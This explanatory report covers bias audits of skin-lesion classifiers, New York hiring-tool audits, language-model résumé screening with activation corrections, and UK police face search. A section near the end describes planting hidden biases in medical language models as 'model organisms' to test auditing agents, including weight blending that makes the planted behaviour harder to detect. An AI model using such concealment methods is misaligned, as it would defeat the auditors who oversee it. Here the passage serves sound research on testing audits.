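### Probing the audited classifier

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, examine the activations of the classifier under audit. Their method needs white-box access and a set of test images with correct class labels, but nobody has to label the suspected bias. For the class "benign", an auditor would follow these steps:

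1. Collect the images that the classifier labels benign, cut them into crops, and record the crops' activations in a late layer.
2. Split these activations into about ten concepts, using a technique called non-negative matrix factorisation. Each crop then becomes a sum of concepts, with weights that are positive or zero.
3. Collect two kinds of mistake: benign lesions that the classifier labelled malignant, and malignant lesions that it labelled benign.
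4. For each mistake, calculate the gradient, which shows how the activations would have to change to make the correct answer more likely. Move the activations one step in that direction, leaving the classifier's weights alone.
5. Record which concepts the step switches on or off.

If the classifier labels a benign lesion malignant, the image presumably still has the features of a benign lesion, so what it lacks is probably the shortcut. Correcting the mistake should switch the shortcut on. A malignant lesion that passes for benign probably contains the shortcut, and correcting that mistake should switch it off. Each concept therefore gets the score

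bias score = ½ × (share of missed benign lesions where the step switches the concept on + share of malignant lesions labelled benign where the step switches it off)

after subtracting the cases in which the step does the opposite. Suppose the step switches on a patch concept for 70 of 100 missed benign lesions, and switches it off for 30 of 50 malignant lesions labelled benign. The score is ½ × (0.7 + 0.6) = 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat anything above 0.55 as a bias concept.

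The researchers checked the results by deleting the suspected concepts from the activations while the classifier was running. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the classifier did worst rose from 45.9% to 63.8%. When they deleted the same number of concepts at random, accuracy was 43.7%. This is good evidence that the classifier had been relying on the concepts the method picked out.

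The result on CelebA is less clear. The task was to recognise blond hair, which the training data linked with women. Deleting the suspected concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random deletion averaged 45.4%, but the results varied so widely that some random choices probably did just as well. The suspected concepts were also only weakly correlated with the gender labels, and the example images suggest that one of them represented hair length and shape. Vitry and colleagues think that gender is spread over too much of the face for small crops to capture as one concept.

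Nobody in this study tried the method on skin lesions, and the ISIC patches would cause a problem. In the biased version of Waterbirds, 5% of the birds are on the "wrong" background, so the classifier can make mistakes that reveal the bias. But if every patch in the auditor's images is beside a benign lesion, no malignant lesion has a patch to switch off. For a concept that represents only patches, the second share in the formula is then zero, so the concept's score can't exceed 0.5 and the audit will miss it at the threshold of 0.55. The auditor would need malignant images with patches, real or pasted in. Vitry and colleagues recommend such targeted tests when the available images contain too few informative mistakes.

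### The patch experiment

*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) tested the patches directly, using concepts expressed in words. An AI model writes 16 descriptions of each image. CLIP then rates how much better each description fits its own image than the other images in a batch of 1,300, which rewards details that distinguish one image from another. Further training makes the model favour the kind of description that scored well, and the cycle repeats ten times.

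The researchers trained the system on unlabelled photographs of plants and animals, then applied it to 29,967 ISIC images without further adjustment. Its descriptions included "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although nobody had given it any artefact names.

They then trained a simple classifier that receives only scores for how well each concept fits the image. To remove the shortcut, they ranked clusters of similar concepts by how well each cluster identified SONIC images, and kept the best ten. They deleted the 6,463 training images that scored highly on any of these clusters, and retrained the classifier using the same list of concepts. Of the deleted images, 95.5% came from SONIC (the precision), and the deletion removed 83.4% of all the SONIC images (the recall).

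The test inserted a patch into images of malignant lesions that the classifier had labelled correctly. The patch caused the classifier to mislabel 74.9% of these images before the filtering and 59.9% after it.

Discovering the patches required no labels, but ranking the clusters to choose which to filter required labels showing which images belonged to SONIC. An auditor without that information would have to spot "green circular patch" in a long list of concepts and realise that it had nothing to do with the disease.

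### Why most of the error remained

A filter that catches 83.4% of the patch images might seem likely to remove most of the problem. But the figures imply that the training data had about 7,400 SONIC images and that about 1,230 of them remained, all benign. Deleting images in this way makes the patches rarer without making them any less reliable as a sign of a benign lesion. A made-up dataset of 1,000 images shows the difference:

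| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 500 | 500 |
| Benign, no patch | 300 | 300 |
| Benign, with a patch | 200 | 33 |
| Chance that an image with a patch is benign | 100% | 100% |
| Utility of the patch | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The retrained classifier has less to gain from the patch, because the patch now helps with fewer images. But nothing in the data contradicts the rule that a patch means "benign". The remaining utility is similar to that of the year in ISIC 2019, and in the G-AUDIT test a mark with that utility could still reduce the AUC by 0.2. (The table's figures have no correction for chance, and the classifiers were different, so this is only a rough comparison.)

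Giving some images more weight wouldn't help either, because the data has no malignant lesions with patches, just as the earlier set of nurses had no men. Pasting patches onto some of the malignant training images would break the link between patches and benign lesions, as would covering the patches in the benign images.

The classifier also kept its patch concepts after the filtering. Removing them might reduce the error but probably wouldn't eliminate it. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) describe a fault called concept leakage, in which the score for one concept also carries information about something else. A patch changes CLIP's internal representation of the whole picture, so it could also affect the score for a concept such as "smooth round border".

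Some of the 59.9% may not be due to the shortcut. A bright disc makes an image unusual, and even a classifier trained without patches might misclassify it. Retraining with every SONIC image removed would show how large this effect is.

The 15-point fall is also hard to attribute entirely to the patches. Nearly all the deleted images were benign, so the retrained classifier had a larger share of malignant examples and probably classified more images as malignant, with or without a patch. Deleting the same number of benign images without patches would have been a useful control. In addition, the researchers tested each classifier on the malignant images it had classified correctly, and these may have differed between the classifiers.

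### Changing the mix of patients

*Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* reports a different kind of intervention on ISIC data. A Dutch and Danish team trained models on seven mixes of male and female patients, from all male to all female. Each training set had about 3,500 images, with equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions and similar ages. The team tested every model on a balanced set and repeated each experiment five times.

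The standard model did clearly better on men when its training data was all male or 95% male. It did about equally well on both sexes when the data was balanced, 75% female or 95% female. It did better on women only when the data was all female, and by a smaller margin. The team suspects that the models pick up cues specific to men, perhaps from body hair or skin texture, but didn't test this. A gradient probe could help to find out if it used images on which the model made enough mistakes.

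The team also trained some models to predict the patient's sex alongside the diagnosis, hoping they would learn features that work for both sexes. This helped when the training data was balanced or mostly female, but failed when it was 95% male, where help was most needed. The model had too few examples of women to learn the difference, and it confidently predicted "male" for nearly every woman.

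Balancing the ages in the training data did not remove the differences between age groups. Models were most accurate on patients aged 50 or under, whether the training data came mostly from younger patients, mostly from older patients or evenly from across the age groups. Wrinkles and uneven pigment may make lesions on older skin harder to classify. There could also be a shortcut within the youngest group, because its malignant cases were concentrated near age 50, while its benign cases covered the whole range. A model that could roughly judge age from the skin could use it to help tell malignant from benign cases in that group, even if the training data had equal numbers in each age bracket.

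This is the same limitation as with the patches. The team balanced sex, age and diagnosis, but acknowledges that image artefacts and skin colour could still affect the gaps between groups. It also based its conclusions on comparing AUC scores visually, without testing for statistical significance. The patterns were also inconsistent outside the ISIC archive. Accuracy fell sharply on smartphone photographs from Brazil, and the gaps between the sexes were much smaller on a set of Italian images taken through a dermatoscope (a skin microscope).

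Changing the mix of patients and filtering out the patches therefore address different problems. The filter did not increase the number of women, and a dataset with equal numbers of women and men could still have patches beside many of its benign lesions and none of its malignant ones.

### Missing, misleading and unused concepts

Concept methods can miss important features. ConceptScope detected labelled features with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.72 across six datasets. It scored only 0.57 on textures, which are important in skin images. Its maps of where a concept appears are also coarse, so small objects are harder to locate.

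They can also report concepts that aren't there. Sinha and Zhang cite experiments in which the model still gave a concept a score after researchers covered the part of the image that contained it. In other experiments, small changes to an image added or removed a concept without changing the model's final answer. A list of concepts may therefore explain the decision poorly even when every item on it sounds plausible.

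Someone also has to decide what each concept means. When Vitry and colleagues used another model to name the background concept for land birds, the output included "bamboo" and "damselfly". A person can see that these point to vegetation, but it takes a dermatologist to decide whether a reddish area on a mole is a symptom or an effect of the lighting.

Finally, a model can encode an attribute without using it. Drenkow and colleagues trained a classifier to diagnose the ISIC 2019 lesions, froze it, and retrained only its last layer to predict other attributes. The new layer predicted the patient's sex with an F1 score of 0.77, so the classifier's internal representation contained information about sex, even though sex was almost useless for the diagnosis (its utility was 0.003). An auditor who looked only at the F1 score might wrongly conclude that the classifier used sex to diagnose lesions.

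Changing the feature and measuring how often the model's answers change, as in the patch test, gives better evidence. A grey disc the same size as the patch would be a good control because it would show how much of the effect comes from covering part of the image. This test needs only black-box access, so outsiders could run it on a commercial product, but they would first have to suspect that the patches affect its answers.

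## Résumé screening: audits that pass and language models that still discriminate

Employers who use software to screen job applicants in New York City must have an independent auditor test it for bias, and they must publish the results. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the world's first law to require such audits for commercial products, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The required test is a simple output audit. A tool can do well on it and still disadvantage applicants from a group for particular jobs, or treat two otherwise identical résumés differently because of the names on them.

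### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend job applicants, or employees up for promotion. The city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer whose recruiters give the score the same weight as an interview, or one that uses software only to search for people who haven't applied.

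The law places the duty on the employer or employment agency, not the software vendor, though the vendor may arrange one audit for all its customers. The auditor must have no part in developing or using the tool and no financial interest in the companies involved, but the city does not approve or list auditors. An audit is valid for a year.

The auditor works out each group's selection rate and then compares it with the highest one:

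impact ratio of g = selection rate of g ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from the rules, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%). Dividing the rate for Black applicants by the rate for white applicants, the highest of any group, gives an impact ratio of 0.84. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The auditor can leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

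The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the audit's date, the source of its data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. The summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it uses such a tool. The notice has to explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

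The law doesn't set a passing score. According to the city's official guidance, employers need not take any specific action because of an audit's results, though other discrimination laws still apply. In one example from the rules, a tool scores "culture fit", and 12 of 16 Hispanic men but only 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median. The impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33, and an employer who published that figure would meet the audit requirement. When people say a tool "passed", they usually mean that every ratio was at least 0.8, the threshold from federal guidelines.

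The audit is also narrow. *Null Compliance* calls it a disparate impact study because it tests for one kind of bias, and only by race and gender. It doesn't cover age or disability. Since it compares only selection rates, it can't show whether the tool picked the qualified people in each group.

### What official reviews found

Few employers have published an audit. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected all the audits they could find by early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

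The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. They also found that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

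The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department with a new commissioner and more money and staff, though it is describing the department's work in general. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. These are small amounts for a large employer, but each day of use counts as a separate violation.

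Better enforcement would produce more audits and more complete ones. It wouldn't change what the audits measure.

### How pooling hides a gap

An auditor may combine data from several employers, and the official guidance states that these employers need not have used the tool to fill the same type of job. Suppose a tool screens applicants for two roles:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
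|---|---|---|---|
| Role 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Role 2 | 5 of 50 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both roles | 55 of 150 (36.7%) | 55 of 150 (36.7%) | 1.00 |

Women do worse in both roles, but the pooled ratio is perfect. Each group's pooled rate is an average of its rates in the two roles, weighted by where its members applied:

women: ⅔ × 50% + ⅓ × 10% = 36.7%

men: ⅓ × 70% + ⅔ × 20% = 36.7%

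Most of the women applied for the role that was easier to get, which made up for their lower chances in each role. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

Pooling results across roles can also create a gap where none exists. A tool might select 60% of both women and men for role 1, and 15% of both for role 2. If two-thirds of the women but one-third of the men applied for role 1, the pooled selection rates would be 45% for women and 30% for men. The impact ratio for men would be 0.67, although the tool treated the sexes equally in each role.

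Looking at each role separately has a cost, because the samples are smaller. American regulators therefore look for a difference that is statistically significant as well as a ratio below 0.8. The usual test divides the gap between two selection rates, s₁ and s₂, by its standard error:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A z of 1.96 or more counts as significant. Role 1 has a z of 2.33, so it meets both conditions. Role 2 has a worse impact ratio, but its z is only 1.55 because the tool selected just 25 people, so an investigator might not pursue it.

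### The Stanford study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for role-level gaps in the records of pymetrics, a vendor of hiring software. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, so the study did not test résumé screening. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers usually rejected the others.

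Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all the applications and found no racial gap large enough to prompt an investigation. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data, then tested each position separately. "Adverse impact" in the table means a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
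|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Dividing 52.5% by 58.3% gives an impact ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants. The paper reports 0.84, apparently an average over positions. Either figure would pass. Yet nearly a third of the Black applicants had applied for at least one position whose model put them at a clear disadvantage. If the models for those positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as they recommended the most selected group, about 41,000 more applications from these two groups would have advanced.

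Pooling by occupation also hid most of the problem. Among the occupational groups, only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8, for Black and Asian applicants. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, illustrated the pattern with an imaginary model whose averages look balanced because it favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

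The "pass" here was the vendor's pooled comparison, not an audit under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce only in July 2023. But the law's guidance permits the same kind of pooling, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors report each position separately.

The researchers corrected the 10.6% figure for the likelihood that some of the hundreds of positions they tested would look bad by chance. Without the correction, it would be 17.6%. They think the true extent is greater, because about 60% of applicants didn't state their race and the analysis left out positions where fewer than 30 had done so. Even a typical position is hard to test. If applicants were spread evenly, each position would have about 90 Black and 350 white applicants of known race, and an impact ratio of exactly 0.8 would be borderline statistically significant.

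Adverse impact doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The researchers had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs, and they couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employer equally well. According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased. The choice of training examples is an obvious possible cause. A model trained to recognise people who resemble current employees will learn from whatever shaped the earlier hiring, much as the health-care algorithm learned from past spending. However, pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it, and an outside team found that it had done so during training for the seven models they inspected. Perhaps the real applicants differed from the people pymetrics used to check its models.

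The study also found a harm that no comparison of groups would detect. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, which is more than would be expected if the models' decisions were independent. The vendor reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so similar models keep rejecting the same person.

Bana told Dunham that employers bear most of the legal risk. Vendors may share it, as *Mobley v. Workday* shows. In that case, a Black job seeker claims that Workday's software screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. The judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law, because it performs screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves.

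### Language models that looked fair in simple tests

Many recruiting platforms now use language models, which can read a résumé and answer questions about it. An auditor can therefore test for bias more directly, by submitting the same résumé twice with different names. Any consistent difference in the answers must come from the name. This paired test separates bias from differences in qualifications, which an impact ratio can't do.

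In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran such tests on real résumés from information technology workers, using names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. The model decided whether to offer an interview, and each prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. Earlier studies had found that such warnings worked, and at first Karvonen and Marks found the same, with gaps between groups close to zero.

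They then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, despite the warnings. With details about Meta, the gap between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small, a model anyone can download. The gap was 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

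The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting all phrases that might have encouraged this, such as "from all backgrounds" in Meta's description, made little difference. Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, and adding the instruction about the top 10% brought it back.

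A recruiter would not have found the bias by reading the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name, and the reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

An impact ratio might not show it either. Interview rates of 62% and 50% differ by 12 points but give a ratio of 0.81, which passes. At rates of 22% and 10%, the same gap gives a ratio of 0.45. Local Law 144 also lets an auditor use test data when there aren't enough real applications, and the city has set no requirements for that data. An auditor could therefore use the kind of simple test in which these models looked fair.

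Other tests found that the direction of the bias depends on the question. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on résumés that were identical except for names or pronouns. The models were about 14% more likely to hire women, but most recommended lower pay for women, which an audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed. The pay gap was under 3 cents in the dollar across all industries and reached 11 cents for one model in one industry.

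### Neutralising race and gender inside the model

Since warnings were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' activations. Earlier research had found that language models often encode an idea such as gender as a direction, meaning that the activations shift the same way whenever the idea is present. The correction has four steps, repeated at every layer of the model:

1. Run the model on texts that differ in the group they describe, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
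2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its usual spread, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives the direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½ × (r₁·u + r₂·u), where the dot measures how far an activation extends along u.
4. When the model reads a résumé, move each activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u.

If the averages for men and women lie at 3 and −1 on the gender direction, the midpoint is 1. Activations at 2.5 and −2 both move to 1. The model then can't use that direction to distinguish men from women, while the parts of each activation at right angles to it stay the same.

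The researchers found the directions using artificial descriptions of people and tried the correction on real résumés. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1 point. The correction also worked when the résumé had no name but listed membership of a college's alumni network. Without the correction, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. College names can also signal prestige or region, but if the preference had been due entirely to those, a correction based only on race and gender wouldn't have removed it.

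The models performed slightly worse afterward. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small lost 0.1 percentage points and Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, while the newer Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7. Where the models had shown no bias, the overall share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8%. Moving the activations to the midpoint was important because a cruder method, setting them to zero along the direction, worked on Mistral Small and Gemma-2 but damaged Gemma-3 so badly that it couldn't give valid answers.

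The correction requires white-box access, so the researchers could apply it only to the models with downloadable weights and could only measure the bias in the commercial ones. The study covered two races and two genders, and its prompts typically had no detailed job description, which a real employer would normally supply. All three commercial models have since had successors, so the gaps don't describe the products on sale today.

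### What remains after the name is gone

Many employers remove names from résumés before screening. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether this is enough to prevent discrimination by 18 language models, using job advertisements from Singapore. They had a model write one résumé for each of 100 jobs, then made 40 versions of each résumé by adding a few lines about languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. These lines suggested that the applicant was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman, but had nothing to do with the job. One version might mention Tamil and classical Indian dance, and another Mandarin and building computers.

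The models easily identified the groups, with F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.91 to 0.98 for gender. The languages listed on a résumé were almost enough by themselves to identify ethnicity. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 with all the clues, and its score barely changed when every clue except languages was removed, but it fell to 0.13 when languages were removed too. The models identified gender from hobbies and activities.

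Tan and colleagues then tested the models' decisions in two ways. In one, a model chose between a résumé with added lines and the original without them, in both orders. A model indifferent to the added lines would give every group a win rate of 50%. In the other, the model scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group achieved the top score for a job. All versions had equal qualifications, so every group should have tied for the top score every time. In both tests, the models systematically favoured résumés with clues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Differences between ethnic groups were larger than those between men and women within a group. Asking for a short explanation before the decision didn't reliably reduce the bias, and made it worse in some models.

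These results are compatible with the preference for women and Black candidates in the American tests, because the groups, clues and models were different. But they make it unsafe to correct a model on the assumption that it is biased in a particular direction. It was also easier to infer a candidate's group from the Singapore résumés than from most real ones, because the researchers deliberately chose stereotyped clues and gave each résumé a matching set. A real applicant might speak Mandarin, follow martial arts and bake.

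Removing the language line from a résumé would hide most of the ethnic signal, but some jobs require a particular language. As in the experiment on seven datasets, deleting a proxy can also remove useful information.

### Removing bias without removing knowledge

A model that can't recognise race or gender would be less useful, because it might, for example, fail to notice that a job advertisement discriminates against women. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) investigated whether stereotypes can be removed without also removing the ability to recognise race and gender. They asked Gemma-2 9B, a Google model with downloadable weights, to match each name in a list with a race or gender, which is mostly a matter of fact. They also asked it to match occupations with a race or gender, where any strong preference is a stereotype. In a third task, it matched occupations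 with levels of education.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders, the same kind of network that finds concepts in images, to split the activations into features. They chose up to 100 features per layer, mainly by attribution, which picks the features that most affect the model's answer, or by correlation, which picks those most active when a particular group appears. They then switched the chosen features off and repeated the tasks.

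For race and gender, switching off the features selected by attribution reduced occupational stereotypes without making the model worse at recognising names. For education, selecting features by correlation worked better, and selecting them by attribution made the bias worse. The mechanisms therefore seem to be at least partly separate, but a method that reduces one kind of bias can worsen another.

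The improvements could be small. The paper measures bias by how far the model's answers are from an even split, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ over groups c of P(c) × log(P(c) ÷ R(c))

P(c) is the share of the model's answers that name group c, and R(c) is the share in an even split. In one case, switching off features reduced the bias measure calculated from these shares by 6% and slightly improved name recognition. If a model had assigned 80% of occupations to men, a 6% reduction in the measure would lower that share only to about 79%.

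A low bias score may also mean that a correction has hidden the bias. Gonen and Goldberg warned of this in 2019 for word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Earlier methods had removed the gender direction, so "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he". But words with the same stereotype, such as "nurse" and "receptionist", still lay close together, and a program could use those neighbours to recover the bias. Shan and Mueller cite this work as a reason to include control tasks.

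The warning also applies to the correction for hiring models, because that correction removes one direction for each attribute too. Its success with college names is good evidence that it did more than improve the score on the original test. But a model may encode race or gender in other directions. An auditor should test the model with clues not used to design the correction, such as the languages and hobbies from Singapore, and check whether the decisions still differ.

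### Testing auditors with planted biases

When an internal audit finds no bias, the model may be fair or the method may be poor. Researchers can test the method by deliberately training a bias into a model and checking whether an auditor who hasn't been told about it can find it. They call the biased model a "model organism", after the animals biologists study in place of humans.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in models that answer medical questions. One model tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, another recommended aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third chose low doses for Asian patients. To check that each bias was in place, the researchers used two sets of questions that differed only in the patient's sex, age or race. If the bias was planted successfully, the model gives the biased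 answer often for patients with the targeted trait and rarely for others. An AI agent then audited the models to try to find what was wrong.

The agent's success depended partly on how the bias had been planted. Its success rose with measures of how closely the altered model still resembled the original in knowledge, conversation and activations. Wang and colleagues had seen the same pattern in biased models released by other teams. One of these had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so it gave no reasons when an auditor asked for them, and the audit did worse. Across 19 models from another collection, general knowledge correlated at 0.76 with how clearly a standard tool could read the planted behaviour from the activations.

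Careless training can also make the auditor's job too easy, by leaving traces in the activations that point straight to the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend training the model on pairs of better and worse answers, then blending it with the original:

weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × biased weights

With q at 1, the planted bias is strongest and the side effects are worst. Lower values of q weaken both.

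Testing an agent on planted biases is useful, but its success rate may not carry over to hiring software. A planted bias such as "Women have rheumatoid arthritis" is a single clear rule. The gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured were a few points wide and appeared or disappeared depending on the wording of the prompt, so an agent would probably find them much harder to detect.

### Why an update can void an audit

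An audit's results describe how a particular model performed with the instructions and applicants used in the test. Local Law 144 lets an employer rely on those results for a year, and the city's rules don't say when a changed model counts as a new tool.

In the hiring experiments, adding a company description to the prompt was enough to increase Mistral Small's gap from 2 points to 11, with the same weights. An employer could cause a similar shift by rewriting its instructions, even if the vendor never changed the model. A new version of the model can also break a correction that worked before. The race and gender directions come from one model's activations, so the developer has to find them again after retraining. The correction method itself may also stop working, as the one that was safe for Gemma-2 badly impaired Gemma-3.

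An audit of past decisions may miss the effect of the update, because it can pool results from before and after. Suppose a tool selects half of the men all year. It also selects half of the women for eleven months, then only 35% of them after an update in December. If the same number of women apply each month, their selection rate for the year is 48.75% and the impact ratio is 0.98. The ratio for December alone is 0.70. The rules allow an auditor to examine a shorter period if the summary explains why, but an auditor who doesn't know about the update has no reason to do so.

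A vendor could check for this by running a fixed set of applications through every new version before release. Bommasani and colleagues did something similar when they had pymetrics score 939 past applicants with 495 of its models. For a language model, the set should include pairs of résumés that differ only in names, colleges, languages or hobbies, and each employer should run them with the instructions it uses. If the gaps change, the published audit no longer describes the tool.

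## UK police face search: what happened after an audit found bias

New York's hiring audits can easily miss a bias, but an audit of police face-search software in Britain found a large one. Police leaders reduced the bias by changing one setting, then reversed the change a month later because the software was producing fewer leads.

### How a search works

The software searches the Police National Database, which combines records from all 43 forces in England and Wales and from others such as Police Scotland. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) explains that police submit a still image of an unknown person, called the probe, from a source such as CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. The software, made by Cognitec, compares the probe with about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. It gives each photograph a similarity score and returns the best matches as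 a list of candidates. A trained operator then compares the faces by eye. If one appears to match, an investigating officer checks it again and looks for other evidence. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month.

The match threshold is the lowest score that puts a photograph on the list. Lowering it can catch suspects that a higher threshold would miss, but it also returns more people who merely look like them. The police once detained each of these people, who may now come under suspicion for an unrelated crime.

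Two rates describe this trade-off for a database of N photographs and a threshold T:

true positive identification rate = searches that return the right person ÷ searches for people who are in the database

false positive identification rate (N, T) = searches that return anyone scoring above T ÷ searches for people who are not in the database

### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a measurement institute. NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, whom London's Metropolitan Police had recruited in 2022 from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). The volunteers stated their own gender and ethnicity. Each had several photographs, some in the style of a custody picture and others casual, including selfies.

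NPL searched for these people among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. "Asian" here mainly means Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi. In 3,513 searches, the database also held a custody-style picture of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so any match in those searches was false.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns somebody when the right person isn't there. The false positive rates at five thresholds were:

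| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

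At a threshold of 0.80, nearly all the false matches for Black volunteers involved women, and Black women also fared worst in the audit of commercial face classifiers. The false-match rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

Journalists often report that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women (9.9% versus 0.1%). The rate for Black women is fairly reliable, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 15%, but the rate for white women is not, because its standard error is as large as the rate itself. That would happen if a single white woman had produced all the false matches. The ratio also depends heavily on the threshold, falling to about 5 at 0.70. At that threshold, however, the gap grows from 10 to 57 percentage points, which would put many more Black women on candidate lists by mistake.

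The strictest threshold, 0.90, removed the false positives but created a different gap, in how often the software found people who were in the database. It found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3% of the white ones and 86.9% of the Black ones. It missed 17% of the Black men. In a police search, missing a guilty person protects them and may leave the victim's case unsolved.

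NPL also estimated who would appear on the lists if the mix of suspects matched recent arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the wrong faces at the top of the list, compared with about 1% of the arrests NPL used. Asian men would be 27%, compared with 7% of arrests, and white men 29%, compared with 69%. NPL points out that the choice of suspects can matter more than the algorithm. With no threshold, switching from equal numbers of each group to the arrest mix raised white men's share of the top candidates from 13% to 47%.

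### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

A false positive occurs when the highest-scoring wrong face passes the threshold. If wrong faces tend to score higher for one group, that group will have more false positives, even though the threshold is the same for everyone.

Suppose the best wrong score varies from search to search along a bell curve, with mean μ for the group and standard deviation σ. Then

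false positive identification rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

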